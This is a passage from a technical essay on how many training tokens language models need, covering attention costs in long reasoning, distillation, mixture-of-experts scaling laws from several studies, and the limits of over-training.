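Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, also counted the computing and memory that attention requires. For answers longer than about 4,000 tokens, they estimate that attention uses 10 to 1,000 times as many resources as the parameters do. Shrinking the model hardly reduces attention's requirements, because the cache that attention uses grows by just 18 percent when the parameters double. In the Qwen3 family, a model with 0.6 billion parameters needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, nearly three times the size of the model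 itself, while the 32-billion-parameter model needs only 8 gigabytes.

They then compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and programming problems, giving each the same total computing resources. Up to about 14 billion parameters, using extra compute for a larger model helped more than using it for longer or more numerous answers. Only the 14-billion and 32-billion models gained from reasoning beyond 10,000 tokens. In another model family, the threshold was 7 billion parameters. Earlier estimates that counted only operations had made small models look much better.

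In the lifetime calculation, costs that do not depend on model size N give no reason to reduce N. Suppose serving costs 3.6 times as much as training. If all of the serving cost scaled with N, it would justify a factor of 100. If only a tenth of it does, q falls to 0.36 and the best factor falls to about 2.5. These figures are again illustrative, and a tenth is near the mild end of the estimates in *Kinetics*.

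The effect may not last. Sadhukhan and colleagues recommend sparse attention, in which the model looks back at only some earlier tokens, and a simple version made generation up to 26 times as fast in their tests. As attention requires less compute, parameters again account for a larger share of the total. They also studied only models that had already been trained, so their results don't show how well a 4-billion-parameter model would have done with several times as much training text.

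*Scale or Reason?* (2025) finds a similar size threshold by comparing small models taught to write out their reasoning with models taught to answer directly, at equal compute for training and inference. The reasoning examples are 5 to 20 times as long, so the same compute could train and run a larger model that answers directly. In most comparisons, the larger model was the better choice or close to it. Reasoning became competitive only at 7 billion parameters and above, and on open-ended tasks.

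Repeated sampling of short answers raises the best token ratio, probably by a lot where a program can check the answers. Long reasoning multiplies the tokens served, which favours small models, but much of the added compute goes to attention, and very small models make poor use of the extra length. For models that mostly reason at length, the best ratio is most likely well above the dense rule and well below what Roberts and colleagues forecast. Settling the question would take an experiment that varies model size, training text and reasoning length together and counts the compute used by attention, and nobody seems to have published one.

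### Getting more from each token by distillation

*Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* argues that small models reach the limit on text first because training them on enormous amounts of it takes so little compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 300 trillion tokens, the whole effective stock, would take 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well under half of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. The returns would be poor, but compute would not prevent it.

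Distillation lets a small model learn more from the same text. In ordinary training, a model learns at each point which token came next. In distillation, a larger model, the teacher, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the small model, the student, learns to reproduce those probabilities. For example, the text might continue "she poured a cup of" with "tea". The student also learns from the teacher's probabilities that "coffee" was almost as likely, "water" was possible and "gravel" was very unlikely.

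*Musings on Text Data Wall* estimates the gain from Google's published results for its small Gemma 2 models, which seem to reach similar performance with half the tokens. If that holds generally, the half-size model in the illustration would need about 1.25 times the text of the full-size one, instead of 2.5 times. The estimate is rough because it relies on one reader's interpretation of one table.

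Distillation also requires compute to run the teacher. Running a 405-billion-parameter teacher once over 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train it. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on the same text takes 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about 17 times less. Distillation therefore takes a lot of compute for a single small student, and is much more attractive to a developer who already has the teacher and can use its outputs to train several students. It is less useful for the largest model in a family, which has no larger teacher.

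Distillation doesn't stop the demand for text from growing with compute either. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) calculates the best number of training tokens for student models of eight sizes, under different assumptions about whether the teacher model's compute counts toward the total. In every case the best number rises with compute, much as it does in ordinary training.

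## How many tokens a compute-optimal mixture-of-experts model needs

Using a mixture-of-experts model changes the compute-optimal split between parameters and training text, whereas over-training a small model deliberately departs from that split to save on running costs. For a fixed training budget, a mixture-of-experts model reaches its lowest loss with fewer active parameters and more text than the dense rule implies. Experiments up to about 10²¹ FLOP support this and give roughly similar estimates of the difference. Their results conflict on whether the difference from dense models grows or shrinks as compute increases toward that of the largest training runs.

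### Why idle parameters shift the balance

If a developer doubles the number of experts in every layer but still sends each token to the same number of them, the active parameter count N stays the same and the compute per token rises only very slightly, because of the router. But the model can store more. Each expert processes only some of the tokens, so its parameters can fit those tokens without also having to fit all the others.

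In the Chinchilla formula, adding experts at a fixed number of active parameters lowers the penalty for limited parameters, A/N^α, but to a first approximation doesn't change the penalty for limited text, B/D^β. At the optimum for a dense model, a little more compute lowers the loss equally whether it goes into parameters or text. When extra experts have already reduced the parameter penalty, adding active parameters lowers the loss less than using the same compute to train on more text.

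If the exponents are again one third, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is (B/A)³. If idle experts cut A by 30 percent, this ratio rises by a factor of 1/0.7³, or about 2.9. With compute fixed, the number of tokens rises by the square root of that, about 1.7, and the number of active parameters falls by the same factor.

The example assumes that experts cut the parameter penalty by the same percentage at every model size. If the cut were larger for large models, the gap between MoE and dense token counts would widen as compute grows, and if it were smaller, the gap would narrow. The basic argument does not establish how the cut changes with model size.

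### Measurements up to 10²¹ FLOP

The most direct evidence comes from repeating the fixed-compute experiments behind the dense rule while also varying sparsity. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, using five compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP and seven levels of sparsity, from dense models to models with 98 percent of their experts idle on each token. For each budget and sparsity, they varied the model size to find the lowest loss. At every budget, the best sparse model had more total parameters than the best dense one, fewer active parameters and a lower loss.

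The figures here are read by eye from published charts of the optima and could easily be off by 10 or 20 percent. At 10²¹ FLOP, the best dense model has about 2.9 billion parameters, and the best model with 95 percent of its experts idle has about 1.3 billion active parameters. Those sizes imply 57 billion training tokens for the dense model and 128 billion for the sparse one, or 2.2 times as many. The number of tokens per active parameter rises from 20, which matches the rule for dense models, to about 99. The increase is smaller in less sparse models. With one expert in eight active, the best ratio is about three times the dense one, and with one in 32 active it is about six times.

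Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (*Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, 2025) trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters on heavily filtered web text. Their MoE models send each token to a single expert, which is as large as the feed-forward network of the matching dense model. They fitted one formula to all the losses. For a fixed number of experts, it has the Chinchilla form, but the coefficient and exponent of each penalty term depend on that number. Solving it gives the following optimal splits, with active parameters first and tokens second.

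| Experts | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion, 9.7 billion | 5.7 billion, 29.3 billion | 18.8 billion, 88.6 billion |
| 2 | 1.5 billion, 11.4 billion | 5.0 billion, 33.0 billion | 17.4 billion, 96.0 billion |
| 4 | 1.2 billion, 13.9 billion | 4.4 billion, 38.0 billion | 15.8 billion, 105.4 billion |
| 8 | 0.99 billion, 17.0 billion | 3.8 billion, 44.3 billion | 14.4 billion, 115.8 billion |
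| 16 | 0.81 billion, 20.7 billion | 3.3 billion, 51.2 billion | 13.2 billion, 126.5 billion |
| 32 | 0.67 billion, 24.9 billion | 2.85 billion, 58.4 billion | 12.2 billion, 136.9 billion |
| Tokens with 32 experts relative to dense | 2.6× | 2.0× | 1.5× |

At 10²⁰ FLOP, each doubling of the number of experts raises the compute-optimal number of training tokens by about 20%. Compared with a single-expert model, the optimal ratio of tokens to active parameters is 3 times as high with 8 experts and 6.5 times as high with 32, which closely matches values read from Apple's charts. Adding experts has less effect at higher compute.

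Much of this table is extrapolated. In Ludziejewski and colleagues' list of runs, the largest with 32 experts had 321 million active parameters and used 16 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Every entry in the 32-expert row is for more compute than that, and the last is for over 300 times as much. The four-expert runs reached about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the 1.4-fold increase for four experts at 10²⁰ FLOP is better supported.

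Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, studied a design closer to current large models. Each layer has 64 small experts, of which four process any given token, plus a shared expert that processes every token. About 92 percent of the experts are idle at a time. The team, at the Chinese company Ant Group, found the best split at budgets between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP for this design and for dense models trained on the same data. They then drew a power law through each set of optima:

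D = 15.26 × C^0.4578 for dense models, and

D = 5.22 × C^0.4905 for MoE models.

The MoE law has a smaller coefficient than the dense law, but its larger exponent more than makes up for this at any realistic compute budget. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the laws give 22 billion tokens for a dense model and 34 billion for an MoE model, about 1.5 times as many. The gap widens with compute under these laws, and at 10²² FLOP they give 180 billion and 323 billion, a factor of 1.8.

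The most recent of these fits is by Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. At Amazon, they trained 150 MoE models with 0.1 to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. Their main subject is which designs run efficiently on real hardware, but the law they fitted also implies a best token count. It is

L = a/T^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/((1 − S)^δ T^γ G^η) + e.

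T is the total number of parameters, and S is the share of them that is idle on any one token. G measures how finely the designer has divided the experts. At G = 4, each expert is a quarter as wide as the dense feed-forward network. The remaining letters are fitted constants.

To find the best split at a given sparsity, write T as N/(1 − S) and keep 6ND fixed. The term with G turns out to matter little at G = 4. Leaving it out, the best token count grows as

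(C/(1 − S))^(α/(α + β)).

With the fitted values of 0.105 for α and 0.207 for β, the exponent is 0.34. Going from 50 percent of parameters idle to 95 percent cuts the active share tenfold, which implies about 2.2 times as many tokens (10^0.34). Solving the full law at 10²¹ FLOP gives 124 billion tokens for 1.34 billion active parameters at 50 percent sparsity, and about twice as many, 246 billion, for 0.68 billion active parameters at 95 percent.

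Those answers correspond to 93 and 364 tokens per active parameter, while Sarkar and colleagues trained their models on only 11 to 70. Their experiments were also poorly suited to finding the best split, because they gave larger models more text. Models with 8 layers got 3 to 8 billion tokens, and all the models with 24 layers got 50 billion. When size and text rise together, it is hard to separate their effects in a fit. They report that the data constrain β and the exponent on G tightly, but that changes in the other constants, including α, can offset one another and leave the quality of the fit almost unchanged. The doubling depends directly on α, so it is weaker evidence than the equal-compute curves.

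The next table compares the results at 10²¹ FLOP. The baseline is a dense model in every row except the last, where it is an MoE model with half its parameters inactive.

| Source | Sparse design | Tokens, baseline and sparse | Tokens per active parameter, baseline and sparse | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | 95% of experts idle | 57 and 128 billion | 20 and 99 | 2.2× |
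| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 97% of experts idle | 29 and 58 billion | 5 and 20 | 2.0× |
| Tian and colleagues | 92% of experts idle | 63 and 104 billion | 24 and 65 | 1.7× |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 95% of parameters idle | 124 and 246 billion | 93 and 364 | 2.0× |

The increases are surprisingly similar, given how different the models are and how much the absolute numbers vary. The best ratio of tokens to parameters for a sparse model ranges from 20 to 364, so MoE models have no equivalent of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A developer would do better to measure the optimum for a dense model on its own data and roughly double the tokens.

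Differences in training data probably explain some of the variation. Ludziejewski and colleagues used a dataset filtered for educational value and found an optimum of only about 5 tokens per parameter for dense models. Sarkar and colleagues used a much less selective web crawl and found the highest ratios of these studies. This fits DeepSeek's finding that better data lowers the optimal ratio, but the studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence.

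The share of parameters that are idle is smaller than the share of experts that are idle, because the model uses its attention layers and vocabulary table on every token. In the largest 32-expert model of Ludziejewski and colleagues, 97 percent of the experts are idle on a given token, but only 94 percent of the parameters are. The difference is larger in models with few experts.

### Whether the gap grows with compute

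The largest training runs use over 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 100,000 times as much as any experiment in the table above. The fitted laws give very different answers when extrapolated that far. The table below shows how many times as many tokens the sparse design needs at each budget. Its Apple row uses a formula that Abnar and colleagues fitted to their results, rather than the curves themselves.

| Fitted law | 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
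|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 32 experts against dense | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Abnar and colleagues, 95% idle against dense | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, 95% idle against 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Tian and colleagues, 92% idle against dense | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The dense rule gives about 18 trillion tokens at 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying that by the values in the last column gives 10 trillion to 44 trillion for an MoE model. In the top row, a 32-expert model's extra need for text disappears near 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and above that it would need less text than a dense model.

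In the scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the exponent on parameters (α) falls from 0.182 for a dense model to 0.156 for a model with 32 experts, while the exponent on text (β) rises from 0.197 to 0.265. The optimal token count grows with training compute C as C^b, where b = α/(α + β). This gives C^0.48 for dense models and C^0.37 for models with 32 experts, so the optimal token count for dense models catches up as compute grows.

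Ludziejewski and colleagues let the exponents change to account for two earlier findings. Aidan Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that the benefit of experts fades as models grow if the amount of training text stays fixed. Later work found that the benefit grows with more text at a fixed model size. The resulting formula can express both patterns, and it closely predicted the losses of 30 held-out runs. But an experiment measures only the total loss, not the two penalties separately, so a fit can attribute too much of an improvement to one penalty and still predict the total accurately within the range of the data.

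There are signs that this happened. Beyond about 14 billion active parameters, the fitted parameter penalty is larger for a 32-expert model than for a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Taken literally, the fit implies that the 31 extra experts in each layer make the shortage of parameters worse, and that the model is better overall only because it learns more from each token. That is hard to believe, and the crossover is at over 40 times the size of the largest 32-expert model in the experiments. By 10²⁶ FLOP, the law recommends about one token per active parameter for 32 experts and about three for a dense model, both of which are implausibly low.

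The formula of Abnar and colleagues has a similar problem. One of its terms depends on total parameters, and another depends almost exactly on active parameters alone. The total-parameter term shrinks much faster as models grow, so at high compute only the active-parameter term is left and idle experts make no difference to the best split. However, the formula fits their own measurements poorly. At 10²¹ FLOP it gives an increase of 1.4 times, while the charts show about 2.2, and at 10²⁶ FLOP its optimum is half a token per active parameter. They describe the measured curves as showing that the best active parameter count falls faster with sparsity at larger budgets, which would mean a widening gap. The curves are better evidence than the formula, but they span only about a 30-fold range of compute, which is a narrow range for judging a trend.

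The widening that Tian and colleagues found depends on a difference of 0.033 between two exponents. The three original Chinchilla estimates differed by more than that, so the difference could easily be an artefact of fitting. Tian and colleagues fitted dense and MoE models by the same method on the same data, which should cancel some of the error, but not errors that affect one architecture more than the other, such as those from a learning rate that suits only one of them well.

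A larger set of MoE experiments, reported in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026), gives a lower exponent. It covers more than 670 models trained at budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, using designs that send each token to 8 of 288 experts. The fitted law for the optimal token count is D = 22.89 × C^0.4563, with almost the same exponent as Tian and colleagues found for dense models. Compared with that dense law, it gives about 1.4 times as many tokens, a ratio that stays nearly constant from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The two laws were fitted to different companies' data, so the 1.4 means little. But the result shows that MoE models do not always have the higher exponent that would make the gap widen with compute.

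The formula chosen by Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* also gives some support for a constant gap. They ran 446 experiments at Tencent, varying the amount of text, total and active parameters, the number of active experts and the share of shared experts. Changing the amount of text moved the curve of loss against model size up or down without changing its shape, so they gave text its own term, b/D^β, which does not interact with the design of the model.

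Their law also uses the same exponent for total and active parameters. If the active share is fixed, total parameters are a constant multiple of active ones, so the parameter terms combine into a single penalty with that exponent. Sparsity then changes the size of the penalty but not how fast it falls, as in the one-third illustration, and the increase in tokens is the same at every budget. Their average prediction error was less than half that of two earlier MoE laws, which is encouraging, though they tested all three on the kind of data they had used to build their own. Their main runs used 10 to 50 billion tokens, a narrow range for detecting whether the effect of more text depends on sparsity.

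Expert size could explain part of the disagreement. Ludziejewski and colleagues, like the studies that found a fading benefit from experts, used experts as wide as a full feed-forward network, while Tian and colleagues used much narrower ones. In the law of Sarkar and colleagues, full-width experts reduce the increase at 10²¹ FLOP from 2.0 to 1.6 times because they raise the penalty for high sparsity. That penalty shrinks as models grow, however, so the increase rises again to about 1.8 times by 10²⁶ FLOP rather than fading.

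How researchers count parameters probably matters too. Ludziejewski and colleagues included the vocabulary tables, which make up about a third of the active parameters in their largest 32-expert model and two thirds in their smallest. Tian and colleagues left them out and counted the compute used by attention exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a roughly fixed offset in the parameter count can make the best ratio drift with compute. The compute-optimal sparse model has fewer active parameters than the dense one, so the vocabulary tables make up a larger share of them, and the drift may differ between sparse and dense models.

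Routing and tuning are harder to assess. Ludziejewski and colleagues skipped some of the tokens assigned to overloaded experts during training, while Abnar and colleagues used software that processes every token. The teams also set learning rates differently. Ludziejewski's team found that models with more experts need a lower rate, and that ignoring this made the 32-expert models perform worse. Sarkar and colleagues found no such dependence after accounting for compute. A tuning error that grows with model size would look like a change in the exponent, but no one has shown that this explains the opposite trends.

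Larger MoE runs don't necessarily test how best to split compute between parameters and tokens. Sarkar and colleagues trained four models with up to 250 billion total parameters to beyond 10²² FLOP. A model with 5.6 billion active parameters was ahead of one with 8.5 billion for most of training, until the larger one caught up at around 10²² FLOP. By then the smaller model had processed roughly 300 billion tokens, or 53 per active parameter, and the larger roughly 200 billion, or 23 per active parameter. If the models were otherwise identical in design, the optimum would lie somewhere between those two ratios. But the larger model also had twice as many total parameters and wider experts, either of which could have helped it catch up.

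For a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with around 95 percent of its experts idle, the most reasonable assumption is that it needs about twice as many tokens as a dense model trained with the same compute, and that this ratio stays roughly constant as compute grows. This matches the best measurements and doesn't depend on small differences between fitted exponents. The ratio at 10²⁶ FLOP could plausibly be 1.5 or 2.5, but it would be surprising if the MoE model needed less text than the dense one. Equal-compute curves for sparse and dense models trained on the same data, at 10²² FLOP and above, would test this much better than another formula fitted to small runs.

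### Choosing a different split

Near the optimum, the loss curve is as flat for an MoE model as for a dense one. Suppose the best MoE design would use twice the dense token count, but the developer keeps the dense token count and makes the active part of the model twice as large. With exponents of one third, the reducible loss rises by 2.7 percent, and an optimal MoE run would reach the same loss with 85 percent of the compute. A developer short of text can therefore use fewer tokens with only a modest increase in loss. Wan and colleagues found that the range of nearly optimal designs widens as compute grows, so the exact optimum may matter even less in large runs.

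Limited memory, by contrast, raises the optimal number of tokens. All the optima above assume no limit on the total parameter count, but a developer has to store every expert in memory. If the total is fixed, adding experts means making each one smaller, so the active parameter count falls much further than in an unconstrained model, and the same compute can process far more text.

Ludziejewski and colleagues compared dense and mixture-of-experts models with 1.1 billion total parameters. Training the dense model on 12 billion tokens takes as much compute as training a four-expert model, with 426 million active parameters, on 31 billion. The four-expert models reached a lower loss than dense models trained with equal compute, but they needed 2.6 times as many tokens. Without a memory limit, the best four-expert model at 10²⁰ FLOP needs only 1.4 times as many tokens as the best dense one. A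 16-expert model that matches the memory and compute of a 1-billion-parameter dense model trained on 10 billion tokens would have 155 million active parameters and train on 64 billion tokens. That is over 400 tokens per active parameter, beyond the range in which the researchers trust their formula.

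## Why sparsity does not raise the text needed for a given loss

A mixture-of-experts model needs about twice as many tokens as a dense model trained with the same compute, but Abnar et al. and Sarkar et al. found that it reaches a lower loss at every budget they examined. Matching the dense model's loss therefore takes less compute, and a run with less compute needs less text. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, argues that this saving in text cancels out the extra tokens that sparsity requires. If so, compute-optimal sparse and dense models with the same loss have trained on about the same number of tokens.

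### The argument

Suppose a sparse model reaches the dense model's loss with m times less compute C, and its best ratio r of training tokens to active parameters is m times higher. The product rC is then the same for both models, so both need the same number of training tokens, D = √(rC/6). The sparse model saves compute only because it has m times fewer active parameters, N = D/r.

Nesov took the numbers from the experiments of Abnar and colleagues, where the best token ratio is about three times the dense one when one expert in eight is active and six times when one in 32 is active. From a chart of loss against sparsity, Nesov estimated the compute savings at about three times and six to seven times, so the two factors roughly match at both levels of sparsity. Abnar and colleagues do not state the savings themselves, so those figures depend on Nesov's reading of the chart.

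Nesov's example replaces Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models, with a hypothetical model in which 97 percent of the experts are idle.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Hypothetical sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 70 billion |
| Total parameters | 405 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 37 | about 215 |
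| Training compute | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

With Llama's compute, the best sparse model would train on about 2.4 (the square root of six) times as much text. Cutting its compute sixfold then divides the token count by the same factor, cancelling the increase.

The Chinchilla formula shows why the saving in compute and the rise in the ratio might be equal. At the best split, the parameter penalty A/N^α is β/α times the text penalty B/D^β. Adding the two gives a reducible loss of

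(1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

A and N have dropped out, so if idle experts lower A without changing B, α or β, the loss of a compute-optimal model depends only on how much text it trained on. With exponents of one third, for example, the 30 percent cut in A that raises the best token ratio 2.9-fold also lowers the compute needed for a given loss by the same factor.

The claim holds exactly if sparsity affects only the parameter penalty. The law that Zhao and colleagues fitted at Tencent largely meets this condition by construction, because its text term does not depend on the model's design. Other laws let sparsity affect the loss in more ways, so they can be used to test the claim.

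### What the published laws imply

The test compares the best dense model at a given budget with the sparse model that reaches the same loss using the least compute. The table shows how many tokens the sparse model needs relative to the dense one.

| Fitted law | Dense model at 10²⁰ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, 92% of experts idle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 32 experts | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
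| Abnar and colleagues, 95% of experts idle | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The top row combines Tian and colleagues' laws for the best token count with their law for the saving in compute, which they call efficiency leverage. For the same design, the saving grows from about 2.5 times at 10²⁰ FLOP to 3.6 times at 10²². The extra text that the design needs at equal compute also grows, and the two trends offset each other to within 5 percent. The data don't justify such close agreement, because the savings come from models trained on over three times their optimal number of tokens, while the token laws describe models at the optimum.

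The law of Ludziejewski and colleagues is the best evidence against Nesov's claim, because adding experts changes its text penalty as well as its parameter penalty. The values for 32 experts are extrapolated, but for four experts, where the runs were large enough, the law still gives about 1.25 times the text at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.1 times at 10²¹. At the scale of these experiments, sparse models seem to need somewhat more text than dense ones for the same loss, but the difference shrinks as compute grows and disappears by 10²² FLOP.

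The values in the bottom row, by contrast, are too low, because the formula of Abnar and colleagues understates how far sparsity moves the best split. The formula also includes a term that falls with sparsity regardless of the amount of text, so a sparse model can reach a given loss with less text.

The measured optima are a better guide. The best dense model at 10²¹ FLOP trains on about 57 billion tokens. With 95 percent of experts idle, the best model trains on about 49 billion tokens at 10²⁰ FLOP and 82 billion at 3 × 10²⁰, so it would reach 57 billion at around 1.4 × 10²⁰. The sparse model would therefore need the same amount of text as the dense one if it matched the dense model's loss with a seventh of the compute. Nesov's readings suggest it needs a fifth or a sixth of the compute at this sparsity, in which case it would need 10 to 20 percent more text. That difference is within the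 error of reading the charts.

At training budgets of about 10²¹ FLOP and above, sparse and dense models need approximately the same amount of text to reach the same loss. This approximation is safer to extrapolate than any single scaling law, but it could be wrong by 20 or 30 percent in either direction. Nobody has published a matched comparison of sparse and dense models near the frontier.

### Ling-mini-beta

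In the largest direct comparison, Tian and colleagues trained a sparse and a dense model on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active. Each layer has 384 small experts, of which 12 process any given token, plus one shared expert. The dense model has 6.1 billion parameters, so its training took just over seven times as much compute.

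The two models finished with losses about 0.01 apart. Tian and colleagues are inconsistent about which was lower, but the difference is small either way. They also mention an earlier DeepSeek result in which a model with 2.8 billion active parameters performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters. Those two models were also trained on equal amounts of text.

These results show that a sparse model can match a dense one with several times as many active parameters without training on more text. Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart both trained well past their best token ratios, however, so the results don't establish whether compute-optimal models would also match. By the laws of Tian and colleagues, the best token count was about 330 billion for the dense model's compute and about 230 billion for Ling-mini-beta's. The second figure is probably too low, since the law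 describes a less sparse design. Either way, both models trained on roughly three to four times the optimal amount of text.

Over-training makes this a weak test of how much text each design needs. By a trillion tokens, most of the reducible loss in both models probably comes from having too few parameters. With exponents of one third, removing a fifth of the text would raise the reducible loss by only about 2 percent, so a moderate difference in how much text the designs need would barely affect the final losses.

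The dense model was also clearly ahead early in training. If sparsity affected only the parameter penalty, two models that match at a trillion tokens should also match at 200 billion. However, the loss partway through a long run differs from the final loss of a shorter run, so the early gap may be weak evidence about how much text each design needs. Training the same pair separately on 100 billion, 300 billion and a trillion tokens would show whether their needs differ, at a modest cost for a large company.

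### Equal loss and equal ability

Loss is only a proxy for what a model can do. Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 across the tests that Tian and colleagues ran, compared with 44.0 for the dense model, so it was at least as capable overall. It did better than the dense model on a set of elementary science questions (75.2 against 68.6) but worse on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems (35.7 against 48.0).

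Abnar and colleagues found a similar pattern in their smaller models. On most kinds of task, models with the same loss did about equally well regardless of sparsity. On reading comprehension, the sparser models did worse, and Abnar and colleagues think this may be because sparser models do less computation on each token. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) cites earlier findings that extra experts help memory more than reasoning, and that models with identical training loss can differ markedly in how well they reason.

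Some of this weakness may be recoverable after training. When Abnar and colleagues had Qwen1.5 models write longer solutions to school mathematics problems, the sparse model's accuracy rose faster with length than they would have expected from a dense model with the same number of active parameters. They tested only one sparse model. Equal loss can fairly be treated as roughly equal capability, with some allowance for weaker reasoning in very sparse models.

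### An earlier date or a weaker model

If the world had only 15 trillion tokens of text, a developer of compute-optimal dense models would use it all in a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer of very sparse models would use it all in a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the same growing supply of compute, the developer of sparse models would run out of text sooner, but its model at that point would be as good as the dense model trained later on the same text.

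Over-training uses up the text sooner and produces a less capable model. A dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, also takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it uses up the text when the sparse model does. But it has no inactive experts to make up for its small size. With exponents of one third, its parameter penalty is 1.8 times that of the 405-billion-parameter model, and its reducible loss is 40 percent higher. A compute-optimal dense model could match that loss with about 5.5 trillion tokens.

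Developers of sparse models still have a commercial reason to over-train. The best over-training factor depends on the ratio of serving compute to training compute. For a model of any size that trains on D tokens and serves M tokens, this ratio is M/3D, so a dense model and a sparse model with the same D and M have the same best factor. If anything, sparsity raises the factor, because cheaper answers attract more use. A developer who uses sparsity and also over-trains runs out of text with far less compute. For example, a sixfold saving from sparsity and an over-training factor of 5 together cut the compute needed to use up the text by a factor of 30, though only the over-training makes the model worse.

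### Adding idle parameters when text is fixed

Nesov concluded that compute-optimal mixture-of-experts models do not relieve a shortage of text. Another commentator objected that when the amount of text is fixed, a developer can keep the same number of active parameters and add inactive ones, rather than use sparsity to save compute. Instead of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta could have trained a model with 400 billion active parameters and 8 trillion in total on the same 15 trillion tokens, and it might have been much better.

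The reply is right, and the formula shows roughly how large the gain is. Suppose this much sparsity is worth a fivefold saving in compute. With exponents of one third, adding the idle experts at a fixed number of active parameters cuts the parameter penalty from 1 to 0.58 and leaves the text penalty at 1. The reducible loss falls by 21 percent, as much as it would from doubling the text in compute-optimal training. Extra parameters could at most remove the parameter penalty, which would halve the reducible loss. That is equivalent to eight times the text or 64 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a developer could gain the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in compute by enlarging the model alone, which is of the same order.

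Such a model is trained on far fewer tokens per active parameter than is best for its design. A developer with plenty of text would use fewer active parameters and train the model for longer. When text is scarce, training for longer means repeating text, and Nesov answered the reply by saying that repetition hurts models with very high sparsity most.

Nesov takes the 10²⁰ FLOP experiments of Abnar and colleagues and supposes that only 2 billion tokens exist. The best dense model would then need about 12 passes through the text, and the best model with 98 percent of its experts idle would need about 31. So many passes would hurt the sparsest models most and favour designs with more active parameters. Nesov suggests that 90 to 95 percent sparsity might then be best, and that 98 percent might do worse whatever the developer's other choices.

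The commentator doubted that the charts supported those particular figures. Nesov accepted that 90 percent sparsity would still beat a dense model, which is enough to support the reply. Later experiments support the direction of Nesov's concern. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that repetition harms sparser models more, and that they lose their lead over dense models somewhere between 16 and 32 passes.

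This objection applies to a developer who has used all the text and wants to put more compute into training, not to the model in the reply, which would see each token only once. Repeating the text makes high sparsity less attractive. Enlarging the active part of the model uses the extra compute without repetition, but makes the model more expensive to run.

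## What limits over-training and sparsity

Over-training and sparsity both increase the number of training tokens used for a given amount of compute, so any limit on how far developers can usefully take either one also limits the demand for text. Over-trained models lose some of their advantage when developers fine-tune or compress them, but the loss is small and mostly avoidable. Sparsity is more firmly limited by the time chips spend exchanging data, and possibly by weaker reasoning in very sparse models.

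### Predicting loss at high token ratios

Early scaling experiments mostly stayed close to the compute-optimal ratio, so developers had little evidence for predicting how an over-trained model would perform. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. From small runs, they predicted the final loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, using 300 times less compute than that model's training took. Its ratio of about 640 tokens per parameter is 32 times the dense rule. They could also predict the model's average error on a set of tests with a twentieth of its training compute. Such predictions get worse at more extreme ratios, as the longest runs of Sardana and colleagues showed.

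These results are for a model at the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Before anyone uses the model, developers fine-tune it to follow instructions and often store its parameters less precisely to save memory. A low pretraining loss is less useful if these changes undo some of the improvement.

### Fine-tuning after very long training

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where more pretraining made the finished model worse. The developers of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, published copies saved at many points during pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned these copies on the same instruction data. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more training were always better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on following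 instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on science questions. The 3-trillion-token copy then performed at the same level as the one trained on 1.5 trillion.

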